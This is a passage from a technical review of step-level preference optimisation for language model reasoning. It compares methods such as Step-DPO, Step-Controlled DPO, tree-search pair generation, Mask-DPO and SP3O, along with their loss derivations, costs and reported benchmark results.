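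Hejna and colleagues' main version has no reference model and replaces each log-ratio term with $\alpha\log\pi_\theta$, where $\alpha$ is a constant like $\beta$. Again, no partition function has to cancel, because a judge who compares advantages has already subtracted the value of each starting state. They prove that the method recovers the optimal policy given unlimited advantage-based preferences, and that DPO is the special case in which both segments have one step and start from the same state.

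In the earlier example of a hard and an easy prefix, a judge who compares rewards usually prefers E2, the worse step after the easy prefix, to H1, the better step after the hard one. A judge who compares advantages prefers H1 77% of the time, as the loss requires. Comparing advantages therefore makes the mismatched pair valid, and the software needs no change because only the judge's question is different.

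The Q-value and advantage readings agree for siblings, because the advantage subtracts the same $V^*(s)$ from both Q-values. The readings can disagree only when the prefixes differ.

### Can judges supply this?

To compare advantages, a judge has to know how well an optimal policy would do from each starting point and after each step. If one proof is nearly finished and another has barely begun, the judge should prefer an excellent step in the second to a clumsy step in the first, even though the first proof is still more likely to succeed.

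There is some evidence that people judge behaviour partly in this way. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) introduced the regret model and found that it improved on the usual assumption that people add up the rewards within a segment. In one example, a fast car is about to hit a brick wall in the first clip and escapes a crash with a scrape in the second. The first clip has the higher total reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes the usual model as covering only outcomes, whereas the regret model can also cover the quality of decisions.

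Judges can also be trained. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran studies with a driving game in which each move costs a point, coins earn a point and the goal earns fifty. Participants followed either model closely when they saw the relevant totals on screen or had been trained to apply the model. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, significant only in some settings. When trained participants moved to a new task, their judgements stopped conforming to one of the two models, possibly because of fatigue. These results are encouraging for short games with known rules, but the analysis assumes that both segments have the same start and length, so it provides little evidence about comparing segments with different starts.

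A more basic problem is that the judge may be wrong about what happens next. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A person who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around will prefer a move off the left edge. A learner with a correct model of the grid that treats this choice as a correct comparison of advantages will infer that the person wants something on the left.

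Marklund and Van Roy instead propose the bootstrapped return, the reward within the segment plus the judge's estimate of the reward that will follow. Under their assumptions, a learner that fits the reward and the estimate separately can recover the person's goals even if the estimate is wrong. This helps less with unfinished mathematics. If only the final answer earns a reward, a comparison of two early steps depends entirely on the judge's estimate, so a loss that trains the policy directly will reproduce the judge's mistakes.

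Conversations have the same problem. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) considers a chatbot that can answer a question at once or ask for more details. A rater can't tell which is better without seeing the user's reply and how the chatbot uses it, so the paper collects preferences between whole conversations.

Hejna and colleagues avoided the difficulty in their main experiments by taking labels from an expert policy. They trained the policy to succeed every time on six simulated robot tasks and used its Q-function to label segments of 64 actions, so the labels satisfy the regret assumption by design. With one comparison per segment and direct access to the robot's state, their method beat earlier ones on five of the six tasks. But nobody has such an expert for problems that no available model can solve.

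The results with real human preferences were mixed. Hejna and colleagues used four datasets of simulated walking and hopping, with 100 or 500 human comparisons each, and first trained a model to predict the preferences and label more pairs. On one hopping dataset, their method scored 109.1, against 88.6 for a method that learns a reward first. On one walking dataset, it scored 48.3 against 71.6. They suspect the regret model fitted that walking dataset badly because one person had labelled it using rules planned in advance.

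For written solutions, rollouts can estimate a step's advantage under the current policy as the success rate after the step minus the success rate before it. The subtraction adds noise. With eight completions per prefix and success rates near one half, each rate has a standard error of about 0.18. Comparing two siblings uses two rates and has a standard error of 0.25. Comparing steps from different prefixes uses four rates, which raises the standard error to 0.35.

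### Comparing partial responses

Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, apply the Bradley–Terry model to parts of a response without asking anyone to judge the parts. They cut the preferred and rejected responses into the same number of pieces, compare the first piece with the first, the second with the second, and so on, and add up the losses:

$$-\sum_i \log\sigma\big(\beta S^w_i - \beta S^l_i\big)$$

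$S^w_i$ and $S^l_i$ are the log-ratios of the $i$-th pieces. DPO adds up the log-ratios before applying the logistic function, while this method applies the function to each pair of pieces separately.

After the first piece, the prefixes usually differ, so their partition functions don't cancel. Oi and colleagues redefine each piece's reward by subtracting $\beta\log Z$ for its prefix, which makes every partition function 1. This is allowed as a definition, but it changes what the comparisons must mean. The redefined rewards have the form of advantages, so the loss is exact only if the preferred response's piece wins each comparison as often as the advantages predict.

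The actual labels come from whole responses, and every piece inherits the label of its response. On the coat tree, suppose the right answer B, B1 is paired with the wrong answer A, A2. The method treats B as better than A, although B is the mistake. If we pair right and wrong answers at random, this wrong order appears in 6% of pairs and the correct order in 56%. In the rest, both answers have the same first step. The method therefore usually favours the better first step, but it doesn't identify which steps caused the result.

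The method nevertheless performed well. Oi and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on GSM8K. With 256 pieces per response, accuracy was higher than with DPO by 1.1 to 3.7 points on GSM8K and 1.4 to 3.0 points on MATH500. With only two pieces, two of the four models did slightly worse than DPO on GSM8K. When a response is divided into 256 pieces, each is much shorter than a reasoning step, so better judgement of steps is unlikely to explain the gains. The method also raised the probability of preferred responses during training, which may account for some of the improvement.

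### Judging the policy that wrote the text

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object to the regret model because judges may not know the optimal policy. They assume instead that a judge compares segments by the sum of the rewards within each segment and the Q-value of its last action, under the policy that produced the segment. A judge who has watched that policy has some basis for predicting how it will continue. For a single step, this sum is the quantity that rollouts estimate.

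The segments can start anywhere because SP3O replaces the DPO loss with a policy gradient. The method converts the judges' preferences into an estimated difference in return, then uses it to make the actions in a segment more or less likely. A segment from an easy prefix tends to win whatever the policy does there, but so do the other segments from that prefix. The policy can't make them all more likely at once, so on average the benefit of an easy prefix has no effect on the update. Assmus and colleagues prove that the resulting gradient is proportional to the true one when the policy being trained also generated the segments.

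They also bound the error from using segments of length $L$ to estimate the policy's value. With high probability, it is at most

$$k\sqrt{L/N} + \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

$N$ is the total number of steps the judge views, $\nu$ is the judge's largest possible error about the final Q-value, and $\gamma$, which is below 1, is the discount applied to each later step. The factor $k$ doesn't depend on $L$ or $N$. It grows as $\gamma$ approaches 1 and as we demand more certainty. Longer segments mean fewer comparisons, so the first term grows. Shorter segments depend more on the judge's forecast, and single-step comparisons are the most exposed to bad forecasts because the whole of $\nu$ remains at $L = 1$. The formula doesn't carry over directly to written solutions, where training usually applies no discount.

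In simulated robot tasks, segments of medium length worked best, as the bound predicts. Assmus and colleagues simulated the judge from the true rewards and queried it 50 times per pair, which let them estimate the size of each gap as well as its direction. Human judges would rarely answer the same question that many times.

In a simpler language experiment, they trained GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, to write less toxic text. They split its continuations into sentences, paired the sentences at random, and preferred the one that a toxicity classifier scored at least 0.05 lower. The method beat DPO on freshly sampled pairs and matched a related method that compares whole continuations. As continuations grew from 64 to 256 tokens, it learned faster while the other two slowed down. But the classifier scored each sentence by itself, and the labels recorded only which sentence was preferred.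 The experiment therefore compared immediate rewards and left out the value term. That is reasonable for toxicity, because an offensive sentence is bad whatever follows it, but the experiment didn't test steps that have to be judged by where they lead, such as those in a proof.

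## How are pairs that share a prefix made, and what do they cost?

To get two steps that follow the same prefix, researchers stop a solution partway and let the model continue it more than once. The methods that use the least compute do this at one point per solution, next to a mistake. Other methods branch at many points and grow a tree. Judging all the sibling steps in a tree by rollouts can take more than a hundred continuations per question.

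### Branching where a solution goes wrong

To make the pairs for Step-DPO, Lai and colleagues first gave the model problems with known answers and kept the solutions with wrong final answers. Their prompt ended with "Step 1:", which led the model to number its steps. Next, GPT-4 or a person read each solution up to the first wrong step. That step became the loser, and the steps before it became the prefix. Finally, the researchers had the model continue the prefix several times. They kept the continuations that reached the right answer and took the first step of one as the winner.

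One of their problems is to find the smallest positive $x$ for which $x + 4609$ and 2104 leave the same remainder on division by 12. The model correctly reduced this to finding the remainder of −2505, but in step 4 it wrote that −2505 + 12 × 210 = 30, when the sum is 15. In the winning step, it divided −2505 by 12 and got the correct remainder, 3.

A continuation that ends correctly can still begin with a wrong step. Suppose a wrong answer to the coat problem began with the mistake B. The prefix is then only the question, and 20% of the right answers the model writes from there also begin with B, because the model recovers in B1. Lai and colleagues therefore suggest having GPT-4 or a person check for winning steps that are wrong and remove them.

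The pipeline produced about 10,000 pairs. Training on them changed accuracy as follows:

| Model | Parameters | MATH before | MATH after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | 7 billion | 52.9% | 54.1% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2 | 7 billion | 54.8% | 55.8% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Qwen1.5 | 32 billion | 54.9% | 56.9% | 90.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2 | 57 billion | 54.6% | 56.5% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
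| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 56.9% | 59.5% | 92.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2 | 72 billion | 61.7% | 64.7% | 92.9% | 93.9% |

The gains on MATH grew with model size, and Lai and colleagues suspect that larger models have more unused ability for the method to bring out. But the 7-billion-parameter models trained for eight passes over the data and the larger ones for four, so size was not the only difference. Training on all 10,000 pairs instead of the 5,000 in the earlier experiment added little, leaving the smaller Qwen2 model at 55.8% and moving the largest from 64.1% to 64.7%.

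Lai and colleagues also tested whether the model or GPT-4 should write the winning step. The smaller Qwen2 model reached 55.8% on MATH with its own winning steps and 55.1% with GPT-4's corrections. The gap is 35 problems out of 5,000, which is about the size of the sampling error. Even so, there is good reason to expect a gap, because the DPO loss contains only ratios of probabilities. If the reference model gives GPT-4's wording a probability of 10⁻²⁰, training can greatly reduce the loss by multiplying that probability by 100, yet the model will still almost never write it.

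Yi and colleagues criticise the reliance on GPT-4 as expensive and a possible source of bias. A PRM can find the first wrong step instead. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a version of Step-DPO that does this as a baseline, with each step label based on at least eight completions. For agents, Liu and colleagues' survey of reward models describes CausalFlow, which intervenes on individual steps to find the one that caused a failure, then pairs that step with a correction that works.

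Another objection, raised in *Full-Step-DPO*, is that Step-DPO learns from only one step of each solution. *CPL* (2024) accepts that pairs at the first error may be more accurate, but argues that they cover too few lines of reasoning. It estimates advantages from a tree search instead.

### Making a mistake on purpose

*Step-Controlled DPO* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) avoids searching for a mistake by starting from a correct solution. The solution is cut after a randomly chosen step, and the model continues from there until it produces a wrong answer. To make mistakes more likely, Lu, Zhou and colleagues raise the sampling temperature, which gives improbable tokens a better chance. The temperature starts at 1.1 and rises by 0.05 with each step, up to 1.4. They raise it gradually because a sudden jump to a high temperature produced garbled text, which contains no reasoning errors to learn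 from.

This method needs no judge, because a program can check the final answers. It assumes that solutions with correct answers have sound steps. Lu and colleagues checked 369 steps from 87 such solutions and found two errors. The new continuation may begin with a good step and go wrong later. This does no harm, because the loss compares everything after the cut, through the final answer.

They mixed these pairs with ordinary DPO pairs and compared the result with DPO on about the same number of pairs. The scores on MATH were:

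| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-Controlled DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, trained on their own data | 43.2% | 45.7% | 47.7% |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 29.0% | 29.3% |
| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| InternLM2-20B | 55.8% | 57.5% | 58.1% |

Only the first lead is convincing. For MathCoder, DPO on a smaller set of pairs scored 42.9%, so most of the 2.2-point lead comes from the DPO baseline getting worse with more data. The high temperature may limit the gains, since it produces some mistakes that the model would seldom make at its normal temperature.

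The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) credits this method and related ones with more faithful and interpretable reasoning. Lu and colleagues' paper supports that with only a handful of examples. In one, a solution uses 4 × (12 − 4) for "4 less than a dozen", and the implicit rewards identify the error after Step-Controlled DPO but not after ordinary DPO.

### Growing a tree

Monte Carlo tree search comes from programs that play board games. It starts with the question as the root of a tree and repeats four operations:

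- **Selection.** The program walks down from the root, choosing one existing step at each prefix.
- **Expansion.** When it reaches a prefix with no next steps, the model writes several.
- **Scoring.** A rollout or a reward model estimates how promising a new step is.
- **Backup.** The program adds that score, and one visit, to the record of every step on the path back to the root.

Selection has to balance steps that have done well against steps that the program has barely tried. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *FastMCTS*, give the usual rule, which is to choose the step $i$ with the highest

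$$\frac{w_i}{n_i} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

Here $w_i$ is the step's total score, $n_i$ is its number of visits, $N$ is the number of visits to the prefix that the step continues, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose the program has tried step A of the coat problem eight times with six successes, and step B twice with one success. With $c = 1$, A gets 0.75 + 0.54 = 1.29 and B gets 0.5 + 1.07 = 1.57, so the program tries B next. With $c = 0.2$, it would try A next.

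Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024) used such a search to make pairs for DPO in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*. Their selection rule also favours steps the policy gives a high probability. The score combines the correctness of the final answer with the model's own evaluation of whether the solution so far is heading in the right direction. At each depth of the tree, the siblings with the highest and lowest Q-values form a pair.

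The self-evaluation works only if the prompt contains the correct answer. On MATH, the chance that a good solution scored above a bad one was 76.6% with the answer and 48.1% without it, which is no better than guessing. *FastMCTS* similarly uses a language model to check intermediate steps and discard lucky guesses. *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (Chen, Liao and colleagues) also uses tree search to label steps.

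Xie and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on their pairs. They trained a control on pairs of whole answers, using a comparable amount of compute. They made new pairs as the policy changed, except in the second row.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 75.9% | 28.9% | 60.6% |
| Tree pairs from the initial policy only | 79.9% | 31.9% | 70.8% |
| Whole-answer pairs | 79.7% | 32.9% | 75.3% |
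| Tree pairs | 80.7% | 32.2% | 76.4% |

With the same compute, training on the tree pairs gave scores about a point higher on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, and slightly lower on MATH. Adding worked solutions to the search raised the MATH score to 34.7%, but the control did not use them. The gain was much larger on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, where the tree pairs gave 74.8% against 63.1%.

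In SPPD, Yi and colleagues use a simpler procedure. The program makes 64 passes through the tree for each question, and the policy writes two candidate next steps wherever a pass reaches an unexplored prefix. At each branch the program picks a step at random, favouring those with a higher average log-probability per token. No reward score guides the search, so the tree stays closer to what the policy would normally write. A PRM then scores every step, and sibling steps whose scores differ by more than 0.5 become pairs.

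In *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026) use Step-DPO to train both a planner, which writes a short description of the next step, and an executor, which carries it out. They branch at only four steps per question, sampling two candidates for each step and running eight rollouts per prefix.

Sequential Monte Carlo ranks the candidates by following several unfinished solutions and giving each a weight. The weight changes after each step according to a learned estimate of eventual success, and falls to zero if the final answer is wrong. It is also corrected for using a smaller model to write the rollouts. The average final weight estimates the chance of success, and the candidate with the higher estimate is preferred.

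### From a tree to training pairs

In the coat tree, the sibling pairs are A over B, A1 over A2 and B1 over B2. A branch pair compares two complete solutions, such as A followed by A1 over B followed by B2. A sibling pair requires an estimate of what will happen after each step, whereas a branch pair needs only the two final answers. However, a branch pair doesn't separate the first step's contribution from that of later steps. Li and colleagues trained a model on correct solutions from their trees and then on branch pairs, which raised its average over eight mathematics tests from 55.6% to 56.6%.

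Xie and colleagues soften the labels of their sibling pairs according to how often the search visited each step. If the winner has $N_w$ visits and the loser $N_l$, the loss gives the reverse order a weight of

$$\alpha = \frac{N_l}{N_w + N_l}$$

With three visits to the winner and one to the loser, $\alpha$ is 0.25, and the loss is lowest when the policy's implicit rewards give the winner a 75% chance of being preferred. All-or-nothing labels would instead push the preference to grow without limit. However, visit counts show how often the search tried each step, not how far apart the steps are in value. If the search visits the loser more often than the winner, $\alpha$ exceeds one half and the loss trains the policy to prefer the step with the lower Q-value. This could happen by chance with only five search iterations per step, as in these experiments.

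A tree can also supply a ranked list of whole solutions. *TPO* starts from Lai and colleagues' dataset, which has a right and a wrong solution to each problem. Qwen2-7B-Instruct adds eight more by continuing the right solution from intermediate steps, and ChatGPT scores all ten with the right solution as a reference. The loss covers every pair in the list:

$$-\sum_{v_i > v_j} \lambda_{ij}\,\log\sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \lambda_{ij} = \big|2^{v_i} - 2^{v_j}\big|\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

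Here $v_i$ is the score of solution $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, $r_i$ is its implicit reward, and $\tau_i$ is its current position when the policy ranks the list by implicit reward. The weight $\lambda_{ij}$ concentrates training on the top of the list. For the same difference in score, a pair ranked first and tenth counts about 59 times as much as a pair ranked ninth and tenth. With two solutions and no weights, the loss reduces to DPO.

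The policy can learn from the list that one wrong solution is better than another, which it couldn't learn from right-or-wrong labels alone. *TPO* reports higher scores than DPO for five models on four datasets.

The method also weights steps within each comparison, which is harder to justify. It matches the steps of the two solutions by position and gives more weight to matched steps that are similar, to make up for shared steps reducing the difference in reward between the solutions. But identical steps cancel whatever their weight. Unequal weights on the later steps also prevent the values of the intermediate prefixes from cancelling, so the guarantee for whole-answer DPO no longer holds.

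### The cost of the continuations

For a solution with ten steps, two candidates per step and eight rollouts per candidate make 10 × 2 × 8 = 160 continuations, while an ordinary DPO pair takes two whole answers. The difference in text is smaller, because continuations from late steps are short and those after the last step are empty. If all steps have the same length, the continuations contain 720 steps and the candidates another 20, compared with 20 steps in the two whole answers. The tree therefore requires 37 times as much text, but it can yield ten pairs instead of one, so each pair would take 3.7 times as much text as an ordinary pair.

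Xie and colleagues' search took about two minutes per question. At that rate, one pass over their 24,000 mathematics questions would take about 30 days on a single A100, a data-centre processor, but they usually stopped after 30% of the data.

Branching at the first mistake takes much less compute. If the model succeeds from the good prefix half the time, it needs two continuations on average to find a winner. It also requires the original wrong answer and a judge to read it. On a problem that the model solves once in fifty attempts, however, finding a winner takes about fifty continuations.

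A PRM can replace the rollouts altogether. Yi and colleagues used one to score 545,990 complete solutions to 10,000 questions, about 55 per question. The method then depends on the PRM's accuracy. On these solutions, the PRM's score at the last step correctly classified 91% of right answers and 87% of wrong ones, using a cut-off of 0.5. This tests how well the PRM judges answers, and is weaker evidence of how well it orders two siblings in the middle of a solution.

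Xiong and colleagues keep the rollouts but generate most of them with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In their tests, a model of that size estimated the chance of success about as accurately as one with eight billion parameters, and ran much faster. The small model was too weak for the hardest benchmarks, so there they used the model being trained.

Ordinary tree search also wastes text by discarding each rollout after recording the result. Li and colleagues keep the rollouts as new branches, and they stop searching below a step when its success rate is very high or very low. On a set of hard English problems, their method produced 5.88 correct solutions per problem from 26,200 tokens, while independent sampling produced 3.46 from 27,800. The solutions in a tree share openings, so they are less varied than these counts suggest. Li and colleagues also vary the mix of worked examples before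 each continuation, and they credit this with solving more problems.

Training on the finished pairs can also take less compute. *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing* puts the prefix, the winner and the loser in one sequence, so the model processes the prefix once instead of twice, and blocks the loser's tokens from attending to the winner's. The probabilities stay the same, and training ran 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast on popular DPO datasets. The method should suit step-level pairs well. With a 500-token prefix and two 50-token steps, it processes 600 tokens instead of 1,100.

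### How often rollouts misorder two steps

Suppose two siblings have true success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and we count the successes in independent rollouts from each. The binomial distribution gives the following chances:

| Result | 8 rollouts each | 32 rollouts each |
|---|---|---|
| The better step has more successes | 72% | 93% |
| Tie | 14% | 3% |
| The worse step has more successes | 14% | 4% |

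If we drop the ties, eight rollouts put one pair in six in the wrong order, even though the gap in success rates is large.

Keeping only pairs whose measured rates differ by more than 0.5 removes most of these errors, leaving 1.4% of the remaining pairs in the wrong order. But this filter discards 93% of pairs like this one, so each usable pair takes about fifteen times as much compute. Yi and colleagues apply their threshold of 0.5 to PRM scores, where it should help with random noise but can't remove mistakes that the PRM makes consistently.

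Xiong and colleagues require the logarithms of the two success rates to differ by more than 0.4, so one rate must be at least about 1.5 times the other. If all the weights are close to 1, the estimated rate is the share of successful rollouts. With eight rollouts per step, three successes against two then pass the threshold, but eight against six do not, though the second result is better evidence of a real difference. The rule is especially lax on hard problems. If two siblings both have a true success rate of 10%, chance alone produces a large enough ratio 64% of the time. The learned estimates of success may reduce this noise, but the threshold does little to remove it.

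Choosing the best and worst of several sibling steps exaggerates the gap further. If five steps each succeed half the time and each gets eight rollouts, the highest and lowest measured success rates will differ by about 0.4 on average, by chance alone. A method that pairs extremes will treat this difference as a strong preference.

### Where to cut the steps

Step-DPO and *FastMCTS* rely on the number the model writes before each step. Xie and colleagues limit each step to 64 tokens. For long reasoning, Xiong and colleagues use another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to divide the training solutions and describe each part.

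Using finer steps increases the number of rollouts faster than the number of steps. Cutting ten steps into twenty doubles the number of places that need rollouts. Each step also affects the outcome less, so the gaps between siblings tend to shrink. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many rollouts at each place, so the same reliability could require roughly eight times as many in total.

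Siblings can also cover different amounts of work. In Yi and colleagues' pair for 64² − 36², the winner stops before the multiplication that the loser gets wrong, so the pair partly rewards stopping early. Rollouts would correct for this because they include the multiplication that still has to follow the winner, but a judge who checks only whether the step is correct would not.

Some solution formats have no good place to end the shared prefix. Lu and colleagues found their method ineffective on solutions written entirely in code, and they limit it to written reasoning or a mix of text and code.

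### When the policy changes

The pairs become outdated as the policy trains. The policy stops making some old mistakes and may start making new ones that no pair covers. Its success rates also change, so rollout labels become less accurate. A label that marks a step as arithmetically wrong stays correct, but the pair is of little use once the policy no longer generates that step.

Xie and colleagues prove a simple version of this. Suppose the data come from a fixed policy that gives some bad answer a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, while the policy in training gives it at least $c$. The chance that this answer never appears in $M$ sampled pairs is at least $1 - 2\varepsilon M$. If it never appears, the policy in training can reach a loss of zero and still produce it with probability $c$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 100 pairs, the chance that it never appears is at least 80%.

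They also prove that sampling from the latest policy avoids the problem if training reduces the loss to zero in every round. Real training leaves the loss well above zero, and their models' accuracy rose and fell in cycles. They suggest this happens because a mediocre answer may lose to a good one in one round and beat a bad one in the next, so its probability falls and then recovers.

In their experiments, adding fresh pairs improved results over pairs from the initial policy alone by 5.6 points on ARC-Challenge, 0.8 on GSM8K and 0.3 on MATH. The gains in mathematics were probably smaller because the initial policy had already trained on a large amount of it, leaving less for new samples to correct. Yi and colleagues grew new trees from their trained model and repeated the whole procedure, which raised MATH500 from 71.0% to 72.2%, a difference of six problems. Xiong and colleagues sample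 new pairs from about 3,000 questions each round, which takes roughly 190,000 rollouts at 64 per question.

### Mistakes that the model later corrects

Models trained for long reasoning often try an approach, check it and go back, so the first mistake may have nothing to do with the final answer. Xiong and colleagues looked by hand for the first error in each of 100 long solutions with wrong answers and found that its position varied widely. An early error leaves the model plenty of room to recover and then fail for another reason.

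Suppose a model writes B in the coat problem, notices the mistake, and then makes an error when it adds the tax. Step-DPO would make B the loser and create no pair for the tax error that made the answer wrong. Rollouts would handle this better. If the model succeeds 95% of the time after B and 96% after A, the gap is too small to pass any reasonable threshold, so the pair is discarded. But rollouts take the most compute for this kind of self-correcting reasoning. If continuations average 4,000 tokens, the 64 rollouts that Xiong and colleagues run per question use 256,000 tokens and produce at most four pairs of executor steps.

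Some filters also remove solutions in which the model recovers from a mistake. Lu and colleagues discard any correct solution that contains words such as "error" or "apologies", so that every step before the cut is sound. Their preferred solutions therefore rarely show the model catching a mistake. A model that depends on checking its own work could learn more from pairs that start just after a mistake, where the winner corrects it (like B1) and the loser continues from it (like B2). A tree contains such pairs wherever it branches below a wrong step. Step-DPO can't produce them, because its prefixes always end before the first mistake.

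## Can step labels be used in a preference loss without a tree?

Yes, but most losses that do this no longer guarantee that the optimal policy minimises them. These losses use complete answers that the model sampled independently, with a label or score on every step. Some use the labels to choose which steps to train on or how much each step counts. Others change the penalty so that the constants cancel, or stop using pairs and learn the constant instead.

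### Masking the good steps of a wrong answer

Whole-answer DPO can penalise correct steps in a rejected answer, and the simplest remedy is to leave those steps out of the loss. Write $u(a)$ for the implicit reward of one step, and split the rejected answer's steps into good and bad ones. The masked loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{a\in y_w}u(a)\;-\sum_{a\in \text{bad}(y_l)}u(a)\Big)$$

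*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea to reduce factual errors rather than reasoning errors. They sample several answers to each question, and a separate model marks each sentence as true or false. The answer with the largest share of true sentences becomes the winner, and the one with the smallest share becomes the loser. The mask makes the loss skip true sentences in the loser and false sentences in the winner.

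On 177 questions about unseen topics, the share of correct sentences from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 49.2% before training, 68.4% after DPO and 77.5% after Mask-DPO. The model that labelled the training data also graded this test. With a different grader, Mask-DPO's lead over DPO was smaller, at 25.6% against 23.4%. When the trained model wrote biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, but the average number of correct facts per biography fell from 16.8 to 12.2. The number of false claims fell by more than the number of correct ones.

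In their PIPA paper, Wang and colleagues apply the mask to mathematics. They treat every step of a right answer as good, so they mask only the rejected answer. They worry that the sum inside the logistic function now depends on how many steps the mask removes, and propose keeping the good steps in the sum but blocking their gradient:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stop}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{a\in y_w}u(a)\;-\sum_{a\in \text{bad}(y_l)}u(a)\;-\;\mathrm{sg}\Big[\sum_{a\in \text{good}(y_l)}u(a)\Big]\Big)$$

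With the stop-gradient operator, sg, the software uses the value in the brackets but treats it as a constant when calculating the update.

The two losses therefore differ in how strongly they train on each pair. If $z$ is the number inside the logistic function, the update is proportional to $1-\sigma(z)$. Suppose the winner's implicit reward is 0.4, and the loser has a good step at 0.5 and a bad step at −0.6. The stop-gradient loss has the same $z$ as DPO, $0.4 - 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.5$, so $1-\sigma(z)$ is 0.38. The masked loss has $z = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0$, so $1-\sigma(z)$ is only 0.27, as if the model were closer to having learned the pair. Wang and colleagues found that the stop-gradient version performed better.

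They also describe the loss as equivalent to Step-DPO on pairs from a tree. This is true when the shared steps are in the prompt, because the rejected response is then only the wrong step, with no good steps to block, and the loss reduces to Step-DPO. If the shared steps are instead at the start of both responses, the loss has the same value as Step-DPO but gives a different update. In ordinary DPO, the gradients of the shared steps cancel. Here the stop-gradient operator blocks their gradient in the rejected response but not in the preferred one, so training raises their probability. Blocking it in both would restore the equivalence. Raising the probability of the shared steps may well help, because Step-DPO never trains good opening steps directly, but this is imitation rather than a comparison of steps.

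Neither loss keeps DPO's guarantee on independently sampled answers. DPO on whole answers is exact because the values of the intermediate prefixes cancel when the steps are summed. Masking a step removes its term from the sum, which introduces an error equal to the change in optimal value across the masked steps. On the coat tree with $\beta = 1$, suppose A followed by A1 beats A followed by A2, and we mask A in the loser. At the optimum, the masked difference is 1.156, although the rewards differ by 1, because step A raises the value by 0.156. The error is larger when the masked steps change the chance of success more.

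The stop-gradient version has the correct difference of 1. But it raises the probability of good steps in winners and never lowers the probability of good steps in losers, so the updates no longer cancel at the optimal policy.

### Weighting steps and tokens

A loss can also keep every step and multiply its implicit reward by a weight. *Full-Step-DPO* trains on all the steps of both answers, using step rewards that a PRM generates automatically. *TIS-DPO* (2024) gives each token its own weight, which it estimates from two extra models. One of them, $\pi^+$, favours high-reward tokens and the other, $\pi^-$, favours low-reward tokens. Let $\ell_t$ be the log of the token's probability under $\pi^+$ divided by its probability under $\pi^-$, limited to a fixed range. The token's weight is

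$$w_t = k\,e^{\mu\,\ell_t}$$

where $k$ and $\mu$ are scaling factors. With $\mu = 1$, a token that is three times as likely under $\pi^+$ as under $\pi^-$ gets three times the weight of a token that both models find equally likely. The range is limited because a few extreme ratios could otherwise dominate training.

Weights don't always break the derivation. Suppose the KL penalty itself varies, with strength $\beta w(s)$ at prefix $s$. The optimal policy then satisfies

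$$\beta\,w(s)\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s)$$

and the intermediate values still cancel along a complete answer. But the weight has to be fixed before the policy chooses the step, because the normalisation at $s$ covers every possible next step. A weight that depends on how good the chosen step or token is, as in *TIS-DPO*, doesn't satisfy this condition.

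A larger weight in the formula strengthens the penalty, so the optimal policy stays closer to the reference model at that prefix. But it also increases the gradient, so training initially moves the policy faster there. With all-or-nothing labels, the policy never reaches a finite optimum, and the faster movement is probably what matters in practice.

*2D-DPO* also uses its GPT-4 scores, which cover five qualities, to weight each sentence. A second version uses scores for helpfulness only. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard and length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, another set of instructions.

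| Model | Test | DPO | Helpfulness scores | Five scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Arena-Hard | 29.4% | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 29.1% | 31.1% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Arena-Hard | 25.9% | 26.7% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 31.7% | 31.8% | 32.1% |

Scoring sentences for helpfulness helped more than adding the other four qualities in two of the four rows, but only one gain is larger than a point. Both versions pair sentences with different prefixes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting.

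### Changing what the penalty measures

In DMPO, their method for agents, Shi and colleagues replace the usual penalty at each prefix with one that compares how often the policy and the reference model visit each pair of state and action. This frequency is the occupancy measure $d^\pi(s,a)$, the share of all the policy's actions that consist of taking $a$ in $s$, with later actions discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The objective becomes

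$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[r(s,a)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(d^\pi\,\|\,d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big)$$

and the same algebra as before gives

$$d^{\pi^*}(s,a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

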